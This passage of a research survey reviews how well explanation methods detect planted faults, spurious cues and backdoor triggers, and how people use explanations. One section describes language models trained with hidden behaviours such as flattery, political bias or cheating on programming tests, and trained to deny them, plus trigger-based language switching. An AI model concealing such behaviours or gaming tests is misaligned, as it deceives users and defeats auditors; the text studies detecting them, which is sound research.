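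Planted faults are usually cleaner and stronger than natural ones, so a method that misses an obvious planted fault is unlikely to find a subtle natural one. Success on a planted fault is weaker evidence of how the method will perform on natural faults, and *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* warned in 2021 that results from such evaluations might not carry over to real debugging.

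### Four kinds of fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers and tested 15 attribution methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP. They scored how alike two attribution maps look, with identical maps scoring 1 and unrelated maps close to 0.

For the spurious cue, they pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then told empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The explanation methods revealed this fault. For 13 of the 15 methods, the maps had a similarity of 0.44 to 0.70 with an ideal map that puts all the importance on the background. A more lenient comparison, which allowed for how each method scores the background on its own, gave 0.78 to 0.98 for all 15.

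They did worse on the other three:

- **Wrong labels.** The team flipped 10% of the training labels. For a mislabelled picture, the map from this model looked much like the map from a model trained with the correct label, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. Someone looking for labelling errors would see nothing unusual.
- **Damaged weights.** The team replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. Several methods that modify the backward pass used to compute gradients, such as Guided Backprop, gave almost the same map after the upper layers had lost everything they had learned.
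- **Unfamiliar inputs.** The team gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other things, such as handwritten digits. Many maps looked similar to those from a network trained on clothing. The order in which they ranked the pixels was usually unrelated, so the numbers could have exposed a problem that the pictures hid.

The team also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog breed classifier. Each person saw photographs, predictions and maps from one of three gradient methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. Across the three methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for the model with the spurious backgrounds, which some people still recommended. Participants rejected the models with other faults more firmly, but mostly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. A spurious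 cue is harder to catch this way because the predictions look right.

### Data that leave the model no alternative

Zhou and colleagues dispute the background experiment's assumption about which explanation is correct. They trained a model on the same data and found that it could also reach high accuracy from the animals alone. A map that highlights the bird may therefore be correct, and the map the experiment treats as ideal, which highlights only the background, may be wrong.

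Their remedy is to make the original features useless. They keep each picture's label with probability r and flip it otherwise, and then add an artefact, such as a watermark, to all pictures with one of the new labels. For two classes, a model that ignores the artefact can expect an accuracy of at most:

max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the labels are coin flips and the limit is 50%. A model with 95% accuracy must owe nearly all of it to the artefact. An explanation should then put nearly all its importance on the region F that the artefact can alter:

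share of attribution in F = Σ |sᵢ| over the pixels in F / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

Here sᵢ is the score of pixel i. The region has to include places where the artefact is absent, because a model can also learn to predict the other class when the watermark is missing.

The team trained 100 networks to distinguish similar bird species, using five kinds of artefact: blur, brightness, colour shift, noise and a watermark. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five methods tested on these (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close to a share of 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69%, but the regions covered 40% of the picture on average, so a random map would have scored 40%. The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent, so they could mislead someone about why the model chose the class without a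 watermark. They were also no better at finding faint artefacts, which people are most likely to overlook.

When r is larger, the bird's appearance becomes informative again and should get some of the credit. Suppose r = 0.8 and the model is always right. The artefact alone raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, a gain of 50 points. Adding it to the bird's appearance raises accuracy from at most 80% to 100%, a gain of at least 20 points. The Shapley value averages the two gains, so the artefact should get at least 35 of the 50 points, or 70%. SHAP's scores followed this pattern for watermarks but not for the other artefacts. *Hide and Seek* (2026) uses a similar design, raising the rate of a planted shortcut from 0% to 100% in steps to see whether the importance of the real image content falls accordingly.

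For text, Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative. The model reached 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the model's attention, hardly more than if attention had been spread evenly. The team recommends that before every real investigation, researchers train a model that must use a known feature and check that the chosen method finds it.

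### Cues that nobody suspects

In all these tests, the researchers knew where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the investigator does not. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the model had put in another class:

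spurious score = share of these pictures that the model moves to the cue's class

A model counted as faulty if the score was above 0.85 and as clean if it was below 0.1 for every cue. Each model's maps for tagged pictures were then compared with an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty model | Hand X-rays, clean model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
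| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag for both the faulty models and the clean ones. For dogs, the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more strongly in the model that did not use it. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it. The spurious score measures this directly, by adding the tag and running the model again, but only someone who already suspects the tag can compute it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

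An investigator who does not suspect the tag may look only at pictures without one, where no map can highlight it. The team compared faulty and clean models on these pictures and concluded that the maps gave no usable warning. The maps did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods on hand X-rays, but a real investigator has no clean model for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations in this situation and concludes, more mildly, that some may be effective at detecting unknown cues.

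The study also included 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction, and some saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how much a concept named by the user matters to a class. A control group saw only predictions. The researchers warned half of the participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median rating, where 5 means "definitely recommend".

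| Participants saw | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the faulty model, and only when given a warning. The SmoothGrad maps lowered the faulty model's rating by a point, but people remained undecided about it when they should have rejected it.

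### Hidden triggers in image models

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in a network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object. For example, a smiley emoji anywhere in the picture made the network label it "bullfrog", and a fork made the network label it "cicada". Four triggers were small patches, four were visual styles such as jellybeans or wood grain, and four were ordinary objects.

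The team tested 16 attribution methods on pictures that already contained a patch trigger, an advantage that a real investigator would lack. They measured how well each method's map matched the position of the patch in 100 pictures, for two networks. As a control, they used an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the network. LIME and a few other methods beat the edge detector modestly on average, but only occlusion beat it consistently. Occlusion covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the output changes, so it comes closest to testing the network directly.

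The team used feature synthesis to look for triggers that nobody has seen. Feature synthesis methods construct pictures that push the network towards a chosen answer, so they look for a general weakness of the model instead of explaining one output. The team showed the results of nine methods to 1,000 people, who had to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The best methods did much better, but none led people to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none worked for the style triggers. Participants also had more help than an investigator would have, because they knew which wrong answer to study and had a list of possible causes.

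### Protected attributes and their stand-ins

The same kind of experiment works on the loan formula, with arithmetic in place of training. Suppose the bank deducts 10 points from applicants in one district:

score = 20 + 60·J·S − 10·D − 10·Z

Z is 1 for applicants who live in the district. Half of all applicants belong to a minority, and 90% of minority applicants live there, compared with 10% of the others. If the groups are otherwise alike, the deduction lowers minority applicants' scores by 9 points on average and the others' scores by 1 point. The minority's average score is therefore 8 points lower, although the formula does not include group membership.

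If the record includes group membership, the SHAP values for a minority applicant from the district, relative to the average applicant, are:

| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Group membership | 0 | −2 |
| District | −5 | −3 |

The interventional value of zero is correct, but it does not show that the formula treats the groups equally, because the district is a proxy for group membership. The conditional value is a sign of this problem but, as with the payroll account, it assigns points to an input that the formula does not use. If the bank does not record the group, neither explanation includes it.

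A nonzero interventional value, computed exactly, shows that the model uses the attribute, because an input that the model ignores always gets zero. The value does not show how the model treats other members of the group. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that an attribute with a value of zero may still affect the output.

Comparing the explanations of many decisions can reveal differences in how a model treats groups that a single explanation would not show. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, trains a second classifier to guess each person's group from the SHAP values of the model's decisions. In the loan example, the district's interventional value is −5 for residents and +5 for everyone else, so guessing "minority" whenever the value is −5 would be right 90% of the time. Ferrara takes any success above chance as proof that the model treats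 the groups differently. The method can expose a model that penalises a group on one feature and favours it on another, so that the average outcomes look equal. But the classifier would also succeed if the groups differed in savings and there were good reasons for the model to use savings, so someone still has to judge whether the difference is justified.

All of this assumes that the model's builder is not trying to hide anything. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, reports that people can build discriminatory models whose explanations look harmless.

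### Language models with planted behaviours

The largest recent experiment of this kind is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models were also trained not to admit to these behaviours. An investigator, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, was told that each model had a planted behaviour but not which one. It could chat with the model and use one additional tool, and then make ten guesses. The team repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool, and another language model judged whether any guess was right.

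With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another language model to write many varied opening texts for the model under investigation to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or alter the model's internals helped less. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than without them. Some tools produced false leads that distracted the investigator from more useful questions.

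None of these tools attributes a single response to parts of the prompt or traces an attribution graph, so the benchmark doesn't show whether such explanations would help. The investigator was also a fairly small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the same evidence.

Smaller studies have tested attribution itself, usually on inputs known to show the fault. *Daunce* (2025) traces an output to training examples instead of words. For sampled prompts that triggered a planted behaviour in GPT models, the most influential examples consistently included those that had planted it. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), attribution combined with a check of the model's internals identified the trigger word in 499 of 500 cases. Both results show that attribution can work well once someone has an output that displays the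 fault, but it does not help them find that output, which is often harder.

### Testing what an explanation suggests

An investigator who suspects a fault in advance knows which inputs to explain. The explanation can still be wrong, as it was for the clean models whose explanations highlighted tags. The investigator still has to change the suspected cause and check whether the output changes.

One AuditBench case shows how a lead from a model's internals can be tested by questioning the model. On one of the models biased against AI regulation, the investigator discovered the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It did so in 8 of 16 when it could also use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's internal numbers as a few readable features, much as a transcoder does. The features pointed to AI governance, and the investigator then asked about AI policy until the bias showed. But with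 tools that generated varied prompts, it found the bias in 15 of 16 runs. On a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder displayed clearly relevant features, but the investigator failed to use them to ask the right questions.

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) planted actors' names as cues in film reviews and found attention heads that focused on the names and pushed the model towards a verdict before it had processed the whole review. Switching off these heads reduced the effect of the names, which is much better evidence that the model relied on them than a high score for a name. *ADAG* applies the same kind of check to attribution graphs. It found groups of features in Llama 3.1 8B responsible for a known way of getting the model to give harmful advice, and adjusting these groups changed the behaviour. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing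 of Specialized Language Models* (2026) makes the check systematic by using attributions to choose which words to alter in new test inputs.

Such checks can also overturn an explanation. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that switch from English to French or German when a fixed phrase appears. In the version with 8 billion parameters, a feature in an attention layer recognised the French trigger perfectly. But switching off the features selected in that layer did not reduce the French output, and activating them produced French on at most 1% of ordinary prompts. By contrast, switching off features in the numbers passed from one layer to the next cut the share of French answers from 82% to 3%, and activating one of them produced French on 89% of ordinary prompts.

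A gradient-based attribution marked several features near the end of the network as drivers of the switch to French. But in a direct test, activating these features almost never produced French, and switching them off left the share of French answers about the same (77%, compared with 71% before). Antoun and colleagues conclude that the features only reflect a language the model has already selected.

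They also trained the autoencoders on text that never contained the trigger, to imitate an investigator who does not know it. These autoencoders still learned features that could make the model write French or German, but the researchers needed prompts containing the trigger to work out how it caused the switch.

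## Experiments with people who use the explanations

After reading an explanation of one output, a person may expect to know what the model will do with another input. Researchers have tested this by asking people to notice that a model relies on the wrong cue, predict its output for a new input, or make a decision with its help. Someone can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others.

For example, suppose a loan officer has Ana's LIME surrogate, −6.7 + 40J + 40S − 10D, and knows that the bank approves scores of at least 50. The surrogate gives all eight kinds of applicant the wrong score but the right decision. The officer would predict every decision correctly in a test, yet would wrongly believe that a job would raise Ben's score. The officer also could not tell from the score or the surrogate whether Ben would repay a loan.

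### Recognising a bad classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments with people when they introduced LIME. In the best known, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

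The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They saw a classifier's predictions for ten photographs, including two it got wrong, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. They said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told huskies from wolves. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
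|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but the test was easy. Both mistakes pointed to the snow, and almost half the students had already thought of it. No group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. The SmoothGrad maps in Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study helped less, perhaps because those participants had to decide whether to recommend a model, whereas the students answered a direct question about how the classifier worked.

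The other two experiments used the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and had a basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. In one experiment, they compared the original classifier with one trained on posts with many misleading words removed. The original was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Participants saw explanations for six documents, with six words each, and chose the classifier they thought would work better in the real world.

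Participants, 100 in each condition, were good at choosing the right classifier, especially when SP-LIME had selected the documents. A simpler method, which removes the most influential words until the prediction changes, also worked, but less well than LIME. Every group saw explanations, so the experiment does not show how well people would have chosen from the documents alone.

In the third experiment, ten people read explanations from the worse classifier and marked words that the classifier should ignore. The researchers retrained it without those words, once for each person, and showed each new classifier to five more people. After another round they had 250 classifiers. Each round took a participant 3.6 minutes on average. The classifiers became more accurate on the web pages, which no participant had seen. They improved more when SP-LIME chose the examples than when the examples were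 random. With SP-LIME, people removed about 200 words in total.

This is good evidence that people can use explanations of single outputs to improve a whole model, because the researchers measured the improvement on different data. But "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with religion, and people following the same procedure would probably miss a misleading word that looked relevant.

### Predicting the model's next output

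In the 2018 anchors study, Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's outputs on new cases. The tasks used census records, records of released prisoners, and questions about two photographs. Participants first saw some of the model's predictions without explanations, and later saw one or two explanations from LIME or anchors. They could answer "I don't know", and the researchers told them to predict only if they were very confident.

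The table shows the results after one explanation. Multiplying the first two percentages gives the approximate share of all cases that people predicted correctly.

| Task | Explanation | Cases answered | Correct when answered | Correct out of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 44% |
| | LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 61% |
| | Anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 43% |
| Rearrest | None | 63.5% | 83.1% | 53% |
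| | LIME | 55.4% | 98.1% | 54% |
| | Anchor | 24.6% | 97.8% | 24% |
| First photograph | None | 39.8% | 61.5% | 24% |
| | LIME | 71.5% | 57.5% | 41% |
| | Anchor | 31.9% | 93.0% | 30% |
| Second photograph | None | 30.8% | 68.4% | 21% |
| | LIME | 54.2% | 76.3% | 41% |
| | Anchor | 27.3% | 98.9% | 27% |

People with anchors were rarely wrong, mainly because they knew when not to answer. They were also faster, taking 13 seconds per prediction on the income task, compared with 28.5 for people with LIME. But in all four tasks, people with LIME predicted more cases correctly. Anchors are therefore better when a wrong prediction would do serious harm, and LIME may be better when any correct prediction is useful.

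With so few participants, the exact percentages are unreliable. For example, on the rearrest task, accuracy with LIME fell from 98.1% after one explanation to 72.9% after two, although a second explanation should not make the model harder to predict. Every participant also started with the round without explanations, so practice may have contributed to the later gains.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a stricter test. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. There were two kinds of test:

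- In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They studied the same examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated the predictions.
- In the counterfactual test, students saw an input and the model's output, and predicted the output for an altered version of that input. They then did the same again with an explanation of the original output.

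Students had to predict the model's output on every input, without seeing an explanation for that input. The model was right on half the inputs and wrong on the other half, so students could not succeed just by giving the correct answer to the task.

Besides LIME and anchors, the study included three other kinds of explanation. A decision-boundary explanation changes the input step by step until the output flips. A prototype model classifies an input by comparing it with stored examples and shows the closest one. A composite explanation combined the other four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns and the last two divide the same responses in different ways.

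| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

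Only the results for LIME on census records and prototypes in the counterfactual test are clearly above zero. Even the LIME result is only moderately strong, because if none of the methods had any effect, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one result this strong about 13% of the time. The intervals for the other methods are wide enough to include useful gains.

LIME may have done better on census records because every record has the same few features, so what a student learns from one record can apply to the next. Two film reviews, by contrast, may share hardly any important words.

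One of the counterfactual questions helps explain why anchors did worse here than in the 2018 study. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered sentence replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the rule no longer applied. In the earlier study, participants could answer "I don't know", but Hase and Bansal's students had to guess. LIME did not help either, because the words it listed all had tiny weights. The model's output changed to negative, and only 7 of 13 responses predicted this.

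The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. They did not reliably make better predictions with explanations they rated higher. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Such ratings are therefore a poor way to find out whether an explanation helps people.

Some newer studies use easier prediction tests. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants saw an explanation of an image model's output and guessed which class the model had chosen for that image. They were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP, which assigns SHAP values to geometric shapes, and 91.7% with Grad-CAM heatmaps. This mostly tests whether people can recognise the object in the explanation and does not show whether they could predict the model's output for another image.

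*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the before-and-after design to language models' explanations of their own behaviour, with both people and language models making the predictions. Language models are cheaper than human participants, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can make predictions without using the explanation, in which case a correct prediction is no evidence that the explanation helped.

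### Do more accurate explanations help people more?

A reader may fail to predict a model's output because the explanation is inaccurate or because they don't understand the explanation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented a classifier whose rule they knew, to separate these causes. It sorted graphs of values over time into two classes according to one part of each graph. The explanation highlighted a region that overlapped with that part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

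The researchers divided 200 participants among these four levels. Each participant practised on 20 graphs, with feedback on the classifier's answers, and then predicted its answers for 20 more. Participants' predictions were less accurate at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but no less accurate at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Less accurate explanations mainly reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

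Even with perfectly accurate explanations, only some participants did much better than chance. Some predicted the answers well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. Improving a surrogate's fidelity may therefore not help readers much if they cannot work out a rule from highlighted regions. The highlights were artificial, though, and real explanations may contain errors that are more confusing than a shifted region.

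### Over-trust among data scientists

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted income from census records. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature and is designed to be readable. Both tools came with charts of single predictions and of the model as a whole.

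The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average, as if someone had filled in missing values. This made the predicted income jump at that age.

| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Missing ages replaced by the average | 4 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 applied to the present | 10 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under several names | 1 of 11 |
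| Education recorded twice | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
| Too few errors shown to suggest improvements | 8 of 11 |

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at age 38, could not explain it, and concluded that it "makes sense". Another trusted SHAP because it was publicly available and so "must be doing something right". No one worked without a tool, so the study cannot show whether the tools helped people find more problems.

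Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable. About two-thirds of all respondents leaned towards deploying the model. Those with the readable model understood the charts better than those with SHAP, which supports Rudin's case for such models, but they did not express suspicion more often. Kaur (2024) notes that several studies have found similar misuse and over-trust among both practitioners and ordinary users.

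### Fraud analysts at work

People rarely have to predict a model's output as part of their job, so Jesus and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts who reviewed real payments to an online shop. A random forest scored the payments, and the analysts decided the ones it was least certain about. They worked first with the payment data alone, then with the model's score as well, and finally with explanations of the score from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method, which works on decision trees.

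Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. The share of fraudulent payments fell from half in the first study to 15%, as in the real review queue. Analysts could also pass a payment to a senior colleague. In two new placebo conditions, the explanations listed either randomly chosen features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

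The second study also measured the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. Approving a fraudulent $100 payment counted as a $300 loss, which included the longer-term costs of attracting fraud. Declining a genuine $100 payment counted as an $80 loss, since the customer might pay another way.

| Analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
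|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 60 | 76.6% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 45 | 82.2% | 51 | 8.9% |
| The same, with LIME | 58.6% | 50 | 83.2% | 58 | 11.6% |
| The same, with SHAP | 59.7% | 46 | 81.9% | 67 | 9.7% |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 | 80.9% | 66 | 10.0% |
| The same, with random features | | | 82.7% | 56 | 9.0% |
| The same, with irrelevant features | | | 81.2% | 62 | 9.7% |

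In 2021, explanations seemed to recover most of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw the score. In 2022, the score improved accuracy and explanations added no measurable improvement. Taken together, the three real methods made decisions significantly slower, and the placebos did about as well. But analysts felt certain of 27% to 36% of their decisions with real explanations, compared with 24% with only the score.

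The two studies disagree less about explanations than they seem to. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the gain in the 2021 study as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues, who ran that study, report that none of the methods differed significantly from the score alone. The remaining difference is most likely due to the share of fraud. Analysts used to seeing mostly genuine payments caught at most 36% of the fraud in the 2021 sample, so their accuracy was low throughout. At the real fraud rate of 15%, approving every payment would be 85% accurate, which is better than the analysts did in any condition, so accuracy is a poor measure of their work. Both studies also had only three analysts, who saw the conditions in a fixed order, so either study could easily have missed small effects.

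A larger experiment supports the 2022 result. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The cases came from four public data sets and a real fraud-detection system. They compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in missing features, with no explanation. The order was random, and all versions used the same display.

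None of the eight versions improved the participants' performance, but explanations consistently made them more confident. Standard measures of an explanation, such as how much the output changes when the features it ranks highest are removed, did not predict whether people found it clear or useful. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, in which people rely too much on a machine. Higher confidence without better decisions is a warning sign of this bias, but it does not prove that analysts accepted more of the model's mistakes.

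### How much could an explanation improve a decision?

When explanations fail to improve decisions, the method may be bad, people may be using it badly, or there may have been little to gain. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose measuring these possibilities separately. They give every decision a payoff and define three quantities:

possible gain = R(all features) − R(no features)

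room left by people = R(all features) − R(people's own decisions)

actual gain = payoff with explanations − payoff without them

R is the average payoff of a decision-maker who uses the stated information perfectly. In one medical example, the payoff of a biopsy is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and the payoff of doing no biopsy is always 0.5. Using the patient's records perfectly would raise the average payoff by about 0.12, and no explanation can raise it by more than that.

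Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation cannot help an ideal decision-maker, because it is computed from the input and the output, and such a person already makes perfect use of both. An explanation can therefore help only by drawing people's attention to information they would otherwise miss or misuse. Fraud analysts already know which details of a payment are suspicious, which may be why explanations added so little.

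The proof assumes a fixed model that the ideal decision-maker understands. In the husky experiment, the students did not know how the classifier worked, and the explanations gave them information about it that the photographs and predictions did not. This is the most likely reason explanations helped people find a flaw in a classifier but did not help analysts find fraud.

Guo and colleagues applied their measures to two earlier experiments. In the first, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews, which they did poorly without help. Highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. The confidence intervals overlap, so much of the benefit may have come from reading more carefully. In the second, people judged whether product reviews were positive, which they could already do well. Four kinds of explanation changed their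 accuracy by −2 to +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations brought no significant improvement.

Guo and colleagues then tested explanations based on a model's internal features, using a language model in place of human participants. The language model had to decide whether another model's training data had included toxic comments. Showing it the five most important features from a sparse autoencoder raised its accuracy by 4 points, well short of what an ideal decision-maker could have achieved with the same features. They recommend that researchers measure how well a small group of people decides without explanations before testing any, and then choose explanations that supply what people are missing.

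## How practitioners use these methods: interviews, surveys and case reports

Researchers showed explanations to the students and fraud analysts in those experiments, but at work someone has to decide that an explanation is worth computing, pick a method and act on the result. Interviews and surveys record how people say they do this. Most of the samples are small and self-selected, so the percentages describe only the people who answered.

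### Who reads the explanations

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) studied how organisations use explanations of single outputs. They interviewed roughly 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists, mostly in technology and finance, whose teams did not yet use explanations. The other 30 or so described how their organisations already used them. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field.

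The data scientists without explanation tools mainly wanted help with debugging. They hoped to learn why a model did badly on certain inputs and which features they could drop. Some also wanted to know whether the model relied on a feature whose values had drifted since training. Others had to answer customers' complaints or get a model through a bank's internal audit.

Among the organisations that already used explanations, feature attribution was by far the most common method, and Shapley values were its most common form. Nobody reported deploying a global explanation method, although some had studied them. Bhatt and colleagues describe eight uses in detail, six of which relied on feature attribution. Engineers read the explanations in five of the eight, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators read them in the other three. Overall, engineers and data scientists used the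 explanations to check models before release, and the people affected by the decisions rarely saw them.

One company in the study helped financial institutions assess credit risk. Before a model's launch, risk analysts reviewed its Shapley values to make sure that it used the same features a person would. Customer support staff could also use the values, which the company converted to percentages, such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". The company did not show the explanations directly to customers but hoped to do so eventually.

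These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the baseline, which is the applicant Ana is compared with. The company's method would credit 45% of Ana's decision to her job, 45% to her savings and 10% to her clean record if it compared her with the average applicant, but 50%, 50% and 0% if it compared her with Ben. An engineer who chose the baseline knows what each set of figures means, but a customer who hears only "45%" doesn't know the baseline or that a job adds nothing without savings.

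Bhatt and colleagues found several reasons organisations kept explanations in-house. Some methods were too slow to run while a customer waited. Some explanations could help an outsider reconstruct private training data. Explanations also often differed from what domain experts believed, and most organisations treated the experts' judgement as the standard. Some organisations had experts vet an explanation before any user saw it.

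Expert judgement is convenient, but it can't distinguish a bad explanation from a bad model. The credit company found that LIME gave explanations that did not match human intuition. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that random sampling may have produced them, but a model that has learned something odd should also get an odd explanation. An engineer can tell which by changing the input and running the model again. Someone who switches to a method with more sensible-looking results may miss a fault in the model.

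### Choosing between explanations that conflict

Krishna and colleagues asked data scientists what they do when two explanation methods disagree. They first interviewed 25 people at US technology and finance companies who regularly used LIME, SHAP or gradient methods. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict.

An online study followed, also with 25 people, about half of them from universities. Twelve of the 25 had taken part in the interviews. Of the 19 who answered a question about their daily work, 14 said they encountered conflicting explanations. Three of the other five had not really paid attention to the issue.

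The researchers showed the participants five pairs of explanations for a neural network trained on the COMPAS records. They had picked pairs that disagreed strongly, and asked which explanation the participant would rely on. Many people chose neither. When KernelSHAP was one of the two, people relied on it 66.7% of the time, compared with 7.0% for gradient times input. They gave three main kinds of reason:

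| Reason for preferring one explanation | Share of reasons |
|---|---|
| The method has better theory behind it or is more recent | 33% |
| The explanation fits intuition better | 32% |
| LIME and SHAP are the right methods for tables | 23% |

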